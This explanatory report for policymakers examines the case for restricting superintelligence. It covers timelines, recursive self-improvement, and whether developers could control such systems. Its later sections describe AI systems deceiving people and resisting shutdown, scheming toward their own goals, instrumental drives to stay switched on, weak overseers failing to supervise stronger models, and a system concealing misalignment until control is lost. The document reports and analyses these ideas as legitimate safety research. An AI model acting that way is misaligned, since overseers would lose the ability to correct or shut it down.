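# The case put to policymakers for acting against uncontrolled superintelligence

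## What policymakers are being asked to accept

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that substantially exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they aim to. Campaigners, researchers and some AI executives have asked governments to treat it as an extreme danger to public safety, and to ban, pause or restrict the work that leads to it. A typical phrase, "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", appears in Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025), the form on which the Washington firm declared that it would lobby for a nonprofit called AI Policy Network. The same phrase appears in AI Policy Network's *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed fifteen months later. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development,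 according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The case for such measures has several steps, and many people accept some and reject others. Examining the steps separately requires a few terms.

### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, writing code or operating a computer. Developers train these models instead of programming them line by line. They run huge numbers of examples through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review for policymakers by more than 100 experts, explains that what the model has learned is therefore stored in a vast set of numbers that no engineer wrote.

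Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. This is hard with trained systems because their goals are not written in any line of code that a developer could look up. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice is a different kind of failure if its operator can still withdraw it.

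Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human involvement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how this could involve hardware as well as software, with better AI helping to design and produce better chips, which help to train better AI. Recursive self-improvement matters to the argument because it could shorten the time between AI that roughly equals skilled humans, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, and AI that far exceeds them. Rendall and colleagues allow that this transition might also be slow, leaving states time to adapt.

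Advocates do not all define superintelligence in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all "strategically relevant activities". The campaign group ControlAI defines it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Defining a system as more powerful than any nation partly assumes, before anyone has offered evidence, that no nation could contain it. Defining it by cognitive skill does not, because a system could beat every human at mathematics and engineering and still run on servers that its operator can switch off.

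### Five premises

Set out in order, the argument looks like this:

1. Superintelligence may be built soon. ControlAI tells visitors to its website that it "could arrive before 2030".
2. Its developers could not control it. "No method exists to contain or control such a system", in ControlAI's words.
3. Losing control could be catastrophic and irreversible. ControlAI warns that superintelligence developed anywhere could cause human extinction.
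4. Competition stops companies and states from holding back alone. The protest group PauseAI (2024) puts it this way: countries and companies will not risk their competitive advantage with a long pause if others carry on.
5. A given government measure would prevent the catastrophe at acceptable cost. For ControlAI the measure is a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

Premises 1 to 3 make up the risk claim, that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Premises 4 and 5 make up the policy claim, that a particular government measure, taken now, is the right response. Judging the two claims takes different expertise. A neural network researcher may be able to judge whether developers can control the systems they train, but have no special insight into whether China would honour a treaty or how many medicines would go undeveloped because of a halt.

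The words "may" and "could" in the list make the risk claim easier to accept, since a legislator need only think the catastrophe possible. But premise 5 then needs more support. A certain catastrophe would justify almost any measure that stopped it, whereas a possible one requires someone to weigh how likely it is against the measure's drawbacks and how well it would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma," in which a government that acts early may choose a useless or harmful measure, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave its public exposed.

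### The reconstruction of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The best-known full statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a paper by safety researchers Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, rewrote the book's argument as a structure of claims. The paper borrowed this form from the safety case, a document in which engineers argue, claim by claim and with evidence for each, that a system is safe enough to use, but used it to set out the argument for danger.

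Their top claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence using current techniques, it will cause civilisational catastrophe. They support this with four subclaims, labelled reachable, unaligned, overpowers and irreversible, all of which have to hold. The table matches the subclaims to the five premises above.

| Premise | Matching part of the reconstruction by Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|
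| 1. May be built soon | Reachable: capability grows with computing power and data, and no barrier blocks current methods short of superintelligence |
| 2. Developers could not control it | Unaligned: developers can neither specify nor inspect the goals that training produces, and most goals give a system reason to seek power. Overpowers: the system gains a decisive advantage over humanity and evades containment |
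| 3. Catastrophic and irreversible | Irreversible: humanity gets no second attempt after extinction, and the system conceals its misalignment until control is already lost. From "unaligned": mere indifference to human survival is enough to kill |
| 4. Competition prevents restraint | No subclaim; the need for a collective decision is an assumption of the framing |
| 5. The measure would work at acceptable cost | Two further claims: a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and governments must enact it now |

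The top claim is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so it contains no date. Timing comes in only with the demand for a treaty now, and Barrett and colleagues list the necessary pace of progress among the assumptions a decision-maker would want to check. Competition also comes in only with that demand. The framing assumes that the decision must be collective, so it leaves out anything useful one nation might do alone. It also leaves out disasters caused by weaker AI and the possibility that a different training method would produce safer systems.

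The case for a policy, rather than just a warning, depends on the two claims in the bottom row. Barrett and colleagues find that the book argues these "far less fully" than it argues the danger. They make this judgement in one sentence, alongside what they call a simplified interpretation, and they did not score the book's chapters against each other. Still, showing the danger does not show that a treaty would work, because all four subclaims about danger could be true and a treaty could still be evaded, collapse or come at the wrong time.

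In November 2025 MIRI staff filled in many of the mechanics by publishing a draft agreement of more than fifty pages, with rules on monitoring chips, inspecting facilities and settling disputes. MIRI's *Summary* addresses whether states would ever sign it mainly by observing that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a near miss. A detailed design helps to show that a treaty is workable, but it doesn't establish that a treaty would do better than the alternatives.

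To see what "conjunctive" implies, suppose a minister gives each of the four subclaims an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it are. (The numbers are illustrative; Barrett and colleagues assign none.) The chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. This minister should reject the book's title as a prediction but still be very alarmed. If the two treaty claims also get 80% each on the same terms, the chance that the whole case for a treaty holds falls to about 26%. But treaty claims are less all-or-nothing than this suggests. A treaty that only halved the danger might be well worth having, and one that stopped it completely might still be a worse choice than a less burdensome measure that did nearly as well.

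The minister therefore has to compare the consequences of being wrong either way. Barrett and colleagues weigh extinction against the economic, military, scientific and medical benefits that a nation gives up by halting, and the danger of falling behind countries that do not sign. They note that either decision can in principle be reversed, since a state can withdraw from a treaty or join one later. But once somebody has built an uncontrollable system, joining later is no longer possible.

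Evidence cannot settle the matter in the usual way, because the system does not exist and has no close predecessor. Barrett and colleagues write that in such cases reviewers can judge only the quality of the reasoning. They advise making decisions in a way that lets understanding grow, through gradual deployment and repeated development. This advice is sensible for most new technology, but whether it applies here depends on the subclaim about irreversibility. If a misaligned system hides its misalignment until people have lost control, gradual deployment may produce reassuring results right up to the failure. Anyone who expects useful warning signs has much less reason to want a halt today.

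### Accepting one claim without the other

A legislator could accept the whole risk claim, including extinction, but vote against a ban because she expects it to bind careful developers and miss careless ones. She might ask instead for a slowdown that rival powers can verify. Another legislator could find talk of extinction far-fetched but see that AI agents are starting to run systems people depend on. He could vote to give a regulator the legal power to order an agent shut down when it misbehaves, without holding any view about superintelligence.

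Both positions appear in real proposals. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Thomas Larsen and his co-authors for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. ControlAI's website quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warning that "we seriously risk human extinction by building superintelligence." Yet the strategy he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which the CAIS Action Fund promotes to policymakers, rests on deterrence, nonproliferation and competition. The other position appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), whose expert panels converged on "no-regrets" steps to improve preparedness, which make sense even if the worst predictions are wrong.

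### Who is asking, and for what

Six organisations come up repeatedly in this debate. Listed roughly from the mildest request to the most sweeping, they are:

- The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that aims to educate policymakers and the public. Alliance for Secure AI's *Our Priorities* asks for baseline standards for testing advanced models before and after deployment.
- AI Policy Network, which lobbies the US Congress. Its chief operating officer, Starr, in *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, names transparency requirements and data-centre security as goals; its 2026 filing adds bills on model evaluation, whistleblowers and chip exports, and funding for alignment research.
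- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank. It wants a prohibition on developing superintelligence that stays until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* it also called for mandatory "off-switches".
- ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. It wants a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
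- PauseAI, a protest movement. It wants a treaty that pauses the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, until developers can make them safe and keep them under democratic control.
- MIRI, which wants an international agreement, beginning with the United States and China, that bars work towards superintelligence and caps the computation used in training.

An organisation's warnings are a poor guide to how much it asks of policymakers. AI Policy Network's filings contain some of the starkest language in Washington, but the measures it describes are mostly about testing, disclosure and security. Mark Beall, who runs its dealings with Congress, also signed FLI's call for a prohibition. Even that call has been interpreted in different ways. News outlets reported it as a ban, but another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not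 a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

ControlAI asks for different things in Britain and the United States. More than 100 British parliamentarians support its *Campaign Statement*. The *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and requests "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but does not use the word "prohibition". In the United States, the group has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages urging their representatives to support legislation that prohibits superintelligence. Signing the British statement is therefore good evidence that a parliamentarian is concerned about the risk and supports regulation, but weak evidence that they support a ban.

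The requests at the other end of the list would restrict AI systems well below superintelligence. PauseAI would stop training runs above 10^25 arithmetic operations unless developers could guarantee safety. MIRI would prohibit runs above 10^24, although, according to its own summary, developers had already trained about 30 models past 10^25 by 2025. A legislator who agrees to "stop superintelligence" on these terms has agreed to stop training at a scale that companies already use. The argument for such low limits is that nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies, so the limit must be set well below it. That may be right, but it makes the sacrifice considered in premise 5 much larger than "stop superintelligence" suggests.

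### Who disagrees, and with which premise

Some sceptics think superintelligence is too distant to regulate. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, comparing the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Others question how fast change will come more than whether superintelligence will arrive. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes runaway self-improvement, and the political scientist James Fearon, among others cited by Rendall and colleagues, points out that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. Engineers who expect ordinary testing and oversight to keep pace with the technology reject premise 2 instead.

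Some opponents of restraint believe the technology will be powerful and fear that holding back would help a rival take the lead. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Industry opponents focus on regulation itself. Technology executives and investors committed more than $100 million to a political network that campaigns against AI rules, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. Other critics suspect that the warnings serve the companies making them, or complain that they distract from harm AI is already doing.

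## The premise that superintelligence may be built soon

Lawmakers have mostly heard this premise as a description of AI companies' plans. In 2025 Helen Toner of CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, told a House subcommittee that the leading companies were trying to build AGI and that their chief executives expected to have it within two to five years. She said the companies then planned to build superintelligence. Toner had sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, and her written testimony quoted the executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was three to five years away.

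Most of those dates are for AGI, so ControlAI's statement that superintelligence "could arrive before 2030" requires assuming that the step from AGI to superintelligence will be short. Executives' forecasts are weak evidence on their own. Better evidence comes from measuring how fast models improve and checking whether AI has begun to speed up the research that produces the next model.

### Time horizons

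The measurement people quote most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR assembles a large set of tasks, mainly in software engineering and machine learning research, and times skilled people doing them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

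Here t is the time a task takes a human, and h and β are numbers that METR adjusts to fit the curve to the model's results. A larger β makes success fall off more steeply as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR calls this the model's time horizon. It measures difficulty in hours of human labour, and the AI may finish much faster.

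A model's 50% time horizon is much longer than the tasks it can complete reliably. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, that METR's original figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the curve of success rate against task length (β is about 0.8), which gives GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

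When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

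The extrapolated horizon is the present horizon multiplied by 2 raised to the number of doublings. A year contains 3.3 doublings at the recent rate of one every 3.6 months, and 1.7 at the older rate of one every 7 months. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon after one year | 272 hours (about 7 working weeks) | 89 hours (about 2 working weeks) |
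| Horizon after two years | 2,740 hours (over 16 months of work) | 291 hours (about 7 working weeks) |
| Date when the horizon reaches a working year | Autumn 2028 | Summer 2030 |

After one year the two assumptions differ by a factor of three, and after two years by more than nine. Errors in the starting level matter much less. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But if the true horizon today is 12 hours instead of 27, the faster trend reaches every later milestone only about four months late. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

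The choice of period and tasks has a bigger effect on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the change since the first version came from METR adding and removing tasks. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one version of GPT-4's by 57%. The longest tasks matter most for this premise, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take.

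A doubling of the time horizon may not always reflect the same improvement in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was, because models were then passing through the 2-to-30-minute range. It doesn't account for the growth since, because difficulty rises steadily again above half an hour.

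A more serious limit is that the 27-hour figure describes progress on the kinds of task that best suit current training methods, while superintelligence by definition covers nearly all cognitive tasks. Companies improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement on three of four measures of capability, and all three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one of them, grading philosophical arguments, models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

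### The pretraining record

Until recently, outsiders could only guess at progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. Loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's own record of its progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that other abilities mostly draw on the ability to predict text, and that companies should use this ability as a common yardstick when they agree on safety measures.

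OpenAI tested each model on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In the usual units, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the model gives the correct next fragment of code about 16% more probability on average. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

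*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to OpenAI's results, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. At the new rate, a company whose model has a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months, rather than the nearly three years it would need at the old rate.

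The steep segment covers less than a year of models from one company, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the comparison may not correct for a change in how the models split up text. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but doubts that it is. Even a perfect record of loss would not give a date for superintelligence, because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The curve supports the premise only as good evidence that one important input to progress has sped up.

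### The feedback loop

Both trends could steepen if recursive self-improvement begins. Building a better model takes ideas, code, experiments and people to interpret the results, and AI may take over some of this work long before the rest.

The argument that AI could rapidly accelerate its own development depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder, and whether anything else, such as the supply of chips for experiments, limits the pace. As a simplified example, suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times faster. The next generations take 8 months, then 5.3, then 3.6, and the total never exceeds 36 months, no matter how many follow. If each generation also requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, because the easy ideas have been used up, every generation takes 12 months and development doesn't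 accelerate.

The best evidence on this premise comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks in 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and that including other developers' models lowers METR's benchmark estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot fully check the reasoning. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's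 Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examined each stage of the loop. Better models had supplied much more research labour than he expected. The pace of progress had also doubled without any faster growth in training compute. This counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips, though compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson thinks runaway progress has become more likely but is still "far from inevitable".

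*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) went further. It comes from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI takeover. They now expect that in 2027 a company will have AI so good at research that the company would rather lose its human researchers than the AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The METR assessment was the biggest reason they changed their minds. Many of the experts who shortened their timelines in November 2026 were reacting to the same heavily redacted document, so their forecasts are not fully independent evidence.

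Progress looks less dramatic in a direct test of research judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so people can't extrapolate them as they do time horizons.

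AI's weak judgement is compatible with the speed-up METR found at Anthropic, because a company can work much faster when AI writes the code and runs the experiments, even if people still supply the ideas and spot the bad conclusions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes roughly this arrangement. In September OpenAI judged that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people still decided what to work on and which results to trust. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Runaway acceleration probably requires AI to take over those decisions too.

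### The sceptical case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most influential case against expecting superintelligence soon in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is trivial. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from getting people to adopt them, and argue that the later stages go only as fast as organisations can change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked. In risky fields such as medicine, caution slows adoption further, and developers need to see a system in real use to learn how it fails there.

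The essay also questions the feedback loop. The number of AI papers was doubling in under two years, but it was unclear whether the field's central ideas were changing any faster, since researchers concentrate on ideas that are already popular. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned against confusing a product's release with its diffusion. Hundreds of millions of people can get access to a new model overnight and keep working much as before.

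This is a strong argument about the economy, but it has a gap as an objection to premise 1, because a company could build superintelligence before hospitals or law firms had adopted any AI. AI research is the only industry that must adopt AI for the feedback loop to work, and it is doing so very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a system gains power only through what people let it do in the world, but that bears more on whether people could control superintelligence and avoid catastrophe than on how soon it could be built.

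Physical limits apply inside the laboratory too. An AI system can generate hypotheses in seconds, but a training run takes weeks, and an experiment on cells or materials can go no faster than the biological or physical processes involved. Some improvements in AI methods may also appear only at larger scale, in which case, as Davidson notes, even highly skilled labour can't substitute for a bigger cluster of chips. These limits could leave AI superhuman at mathematics and programming for years but ordinary at work that depends on data that takes a long time to collect.

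The newest sceptical argument uses the companies' own records. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents at OpenAI finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's benchmark, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is up to 27 hours, perhaps ten times as long. At 80% success the gap is wider. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google's. In real work, unlike in a benchmark, instructions are vague and nobody has written a program to check the answer.

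Naam is right about the level, though an 80% threshold exaggerates the problem. If a fifth of real assignments are impossible as stated, no agent can exceed 80%, however capable. The kind of work affects success more than its length does. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

The trend in the same OpenAI figures is less comforting. In March, agents completed 23% of tasks taking two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks taking four to eight hours. Since they did better on tasks twice as long, their horizon on real work more than doubled in seven months, unless the mix of tasks changed. If the horizon started at about two and a half hours and doubled every seven months, it would reach a working year around 2032, which is later than either date in the table but still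 fairly soon.

### The record of forecasts

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, and the sceptics' errors are easier to find. Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, for June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the result was 50%. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI experts put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. In the previous year's survey, the date for a 50% chance was about 2060.

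Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's record refutes the claim that pretraining had stopped producing gains. But Mowshowitz observes that the same record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He makes an exception for GPT-4.5, a larger model released between them, which scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. Otherwise the sceptics were roughly right about OpenAI's pretraining in those years, but they wrongly concluded that progress would stop. Companies found gains in later stages of training, and then pretraining began producing gains again.

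Advocates have also predicted some advances too early. *AI 2027* predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the summer of 2025. That August, a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that they had reached about 75%. The scenario's fast curve put the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, at four hours by the end of that year, when GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. The *AI 2027* team later pushed its forecasts to later dates. In August 2026 its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that AI would be able to replace human AI researchers before 2029. Three months later the team returned to 2027, after events that its own model had given a less than 4% chance. Amodei's earliest candidate year for AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything was 2026. That year is nearly over, and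 models have not reached that level, since they still fail most half-day research tasks at OpenAI.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), he recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling, with eight-hour horizons by August as one possibility. The actual figure was just over two hours. For 2026, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and METR's estimates for Anthropic were well above that. This record is a reason to distrust forecasts of any single year, but it doesn't support the idea that uncertainty always means a later date.

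### How soon is soon enough

Premise 1 holds only if there is a serious chance that superintelligence will arrive within the time it takes to pass a law and begin enforcing it. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. At the same pace, a law proposed now would become enforceable in the spring of 2032.

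Rejecting the premise on that timetable requires confidence that superintelligence will not arrive before 2030, and the available evidence doesn't justify that confidence. Even in the sceptics' best data, agents are improving quickly at the research that produces better agents, and the people who track this most closely have just been surprised by the speed. The evidence also doesn't show that superintelligence is likely by then. A model with a one-year horizon on programming tasks would still have to master work that nobody can check automatically, including choosing what to research, which people at OpenAI still do themselves. A legislator who puts the chance at one in ten can still accept premise 1, though that chance may justify drafting legal powers and building inspection capacity more easily than an immediate halt.

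The shortest forecasts are a problem for the people who cite them because they leave too little time for ordinary legislation. If superintelligence is built in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, a statute on the European timetable would come years too late, and only emergency powers or a voluntary halt by the companies could be fast enough.

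## The premise that its developers could not control it

British parliamentarians were "very surprised" to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to do it. García Martínez reports this reaction in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, drawing on the introductory briefings she gave for ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she recommends explaining it with the slogan "AI is grown, not built". She also explains that a system can scheme without being conscious or evil, contrary to a common assumption. It only has to work out that the strategy its developer intended is not the best one for its own long-term goals.

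The point about programming is accurate, but it applies equally to good behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request. Both good and bad behaviour come from training, and developers clearly have a lot of influence over the result. The premise therefore needs a further argument that this indirect influence will fail once a system is more capable than the people training it.

### The argument in steps

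A training algorithm scores only what a model does. If two models give the same answers for different reasons, they get the same score, so training cannot select between them.

Several goals can therefore fit the same training record. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game where an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. It had learned something like "go right", which had earned exactly as much reward in training as "get the coin". Placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. But the researchers could do this because they knew which two goals the training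 had failed to separate, and nobody has a list of the possible goals for a general-purpose model.

A mistaken goal would be only a nuisance if people could always switch the system off and try again. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. As a toy calculation, suppose a system can bring about any of nine outcomes if it keeps running, and only one, being off, if it doesn't. If each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that it prefers to keep running is 90%. With 99 outcomes available while running, the chance is 99%. This assumes that the system chooses perfectly and that its goal is in effect drawn at random. Real training is far from a random draw, and developers deliberately reward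 models for accepting correction, so the calculation explains why the worry is reasonable but doesn't estimate how likely a real system is to prefer to keep running.

Some goals give a system a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, considers a system that cares only about what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Let U be the value to the person of the system's plan. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the possibilities, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for a person who knows U, and who will stop the plan if U is negative, is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either. If the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20, acting is worth −2 and waiting is worth 6. The advantage of waiting disappears if the system becomes certain of its judgement,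 and waiting can be the worse choice if the person often makes mistakes. A developer would also have to give a frontier model this goal, which is the problem the coin game illustrates.

The last step is that oversight weakens as systems become more capable than their overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for flaws hidden in code. They measured ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times as often as losing. They estimated that, with a gap of that size, even a well-designed chain of overseers would succeed 52% of the time in the debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three. The differences between games matter as much as the decline, because a large gap in ability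 weakens oversight less where an overseer can check an argument more easily than produce one. One of the researchers, Max Tegmark, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues its point about goals largely by analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and one result was a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. People then invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy that taste with almost no energy, and contraception, which lets them satisfy the sex drive without reproducing. Nobody watching early humans could have predicted either invention. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's preferences to be just as loosely connected to its training, and they expect the mismatch to show only once the system can reshape its surroundings.

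Advocates of action argue that engineers can test a system only while it is too weak to escape them, but their methods must work once it is strong enough to escape. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can go and repair. Engineers who have only fixed problems after seeing them would have to solve this one in advance.

Much of this premise is supported by argument, but some parts are closer to assumptions. The "unaligned" part of the reconstruction by Barrett and colleagues has firm support where it concerns specifying and inspecting goals. The book's argument also requires a superintelligence to pursue fairly stable goals across many situations, although training might instead produce habits that conflict or apply only in certain settings. The gap between intended and actual goals must also be large enough to be deadly. Evolution is a poor guide to the size of that gap,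 because developers constantly inspect their systems, notice problems and change the training, which evolution could not do with early humans. Finally, the argument requires the change from containable to uncontainable to be abrupt, or at least well hidden, so that fixes made before the change fail after it.

### What AI agents did in 2026

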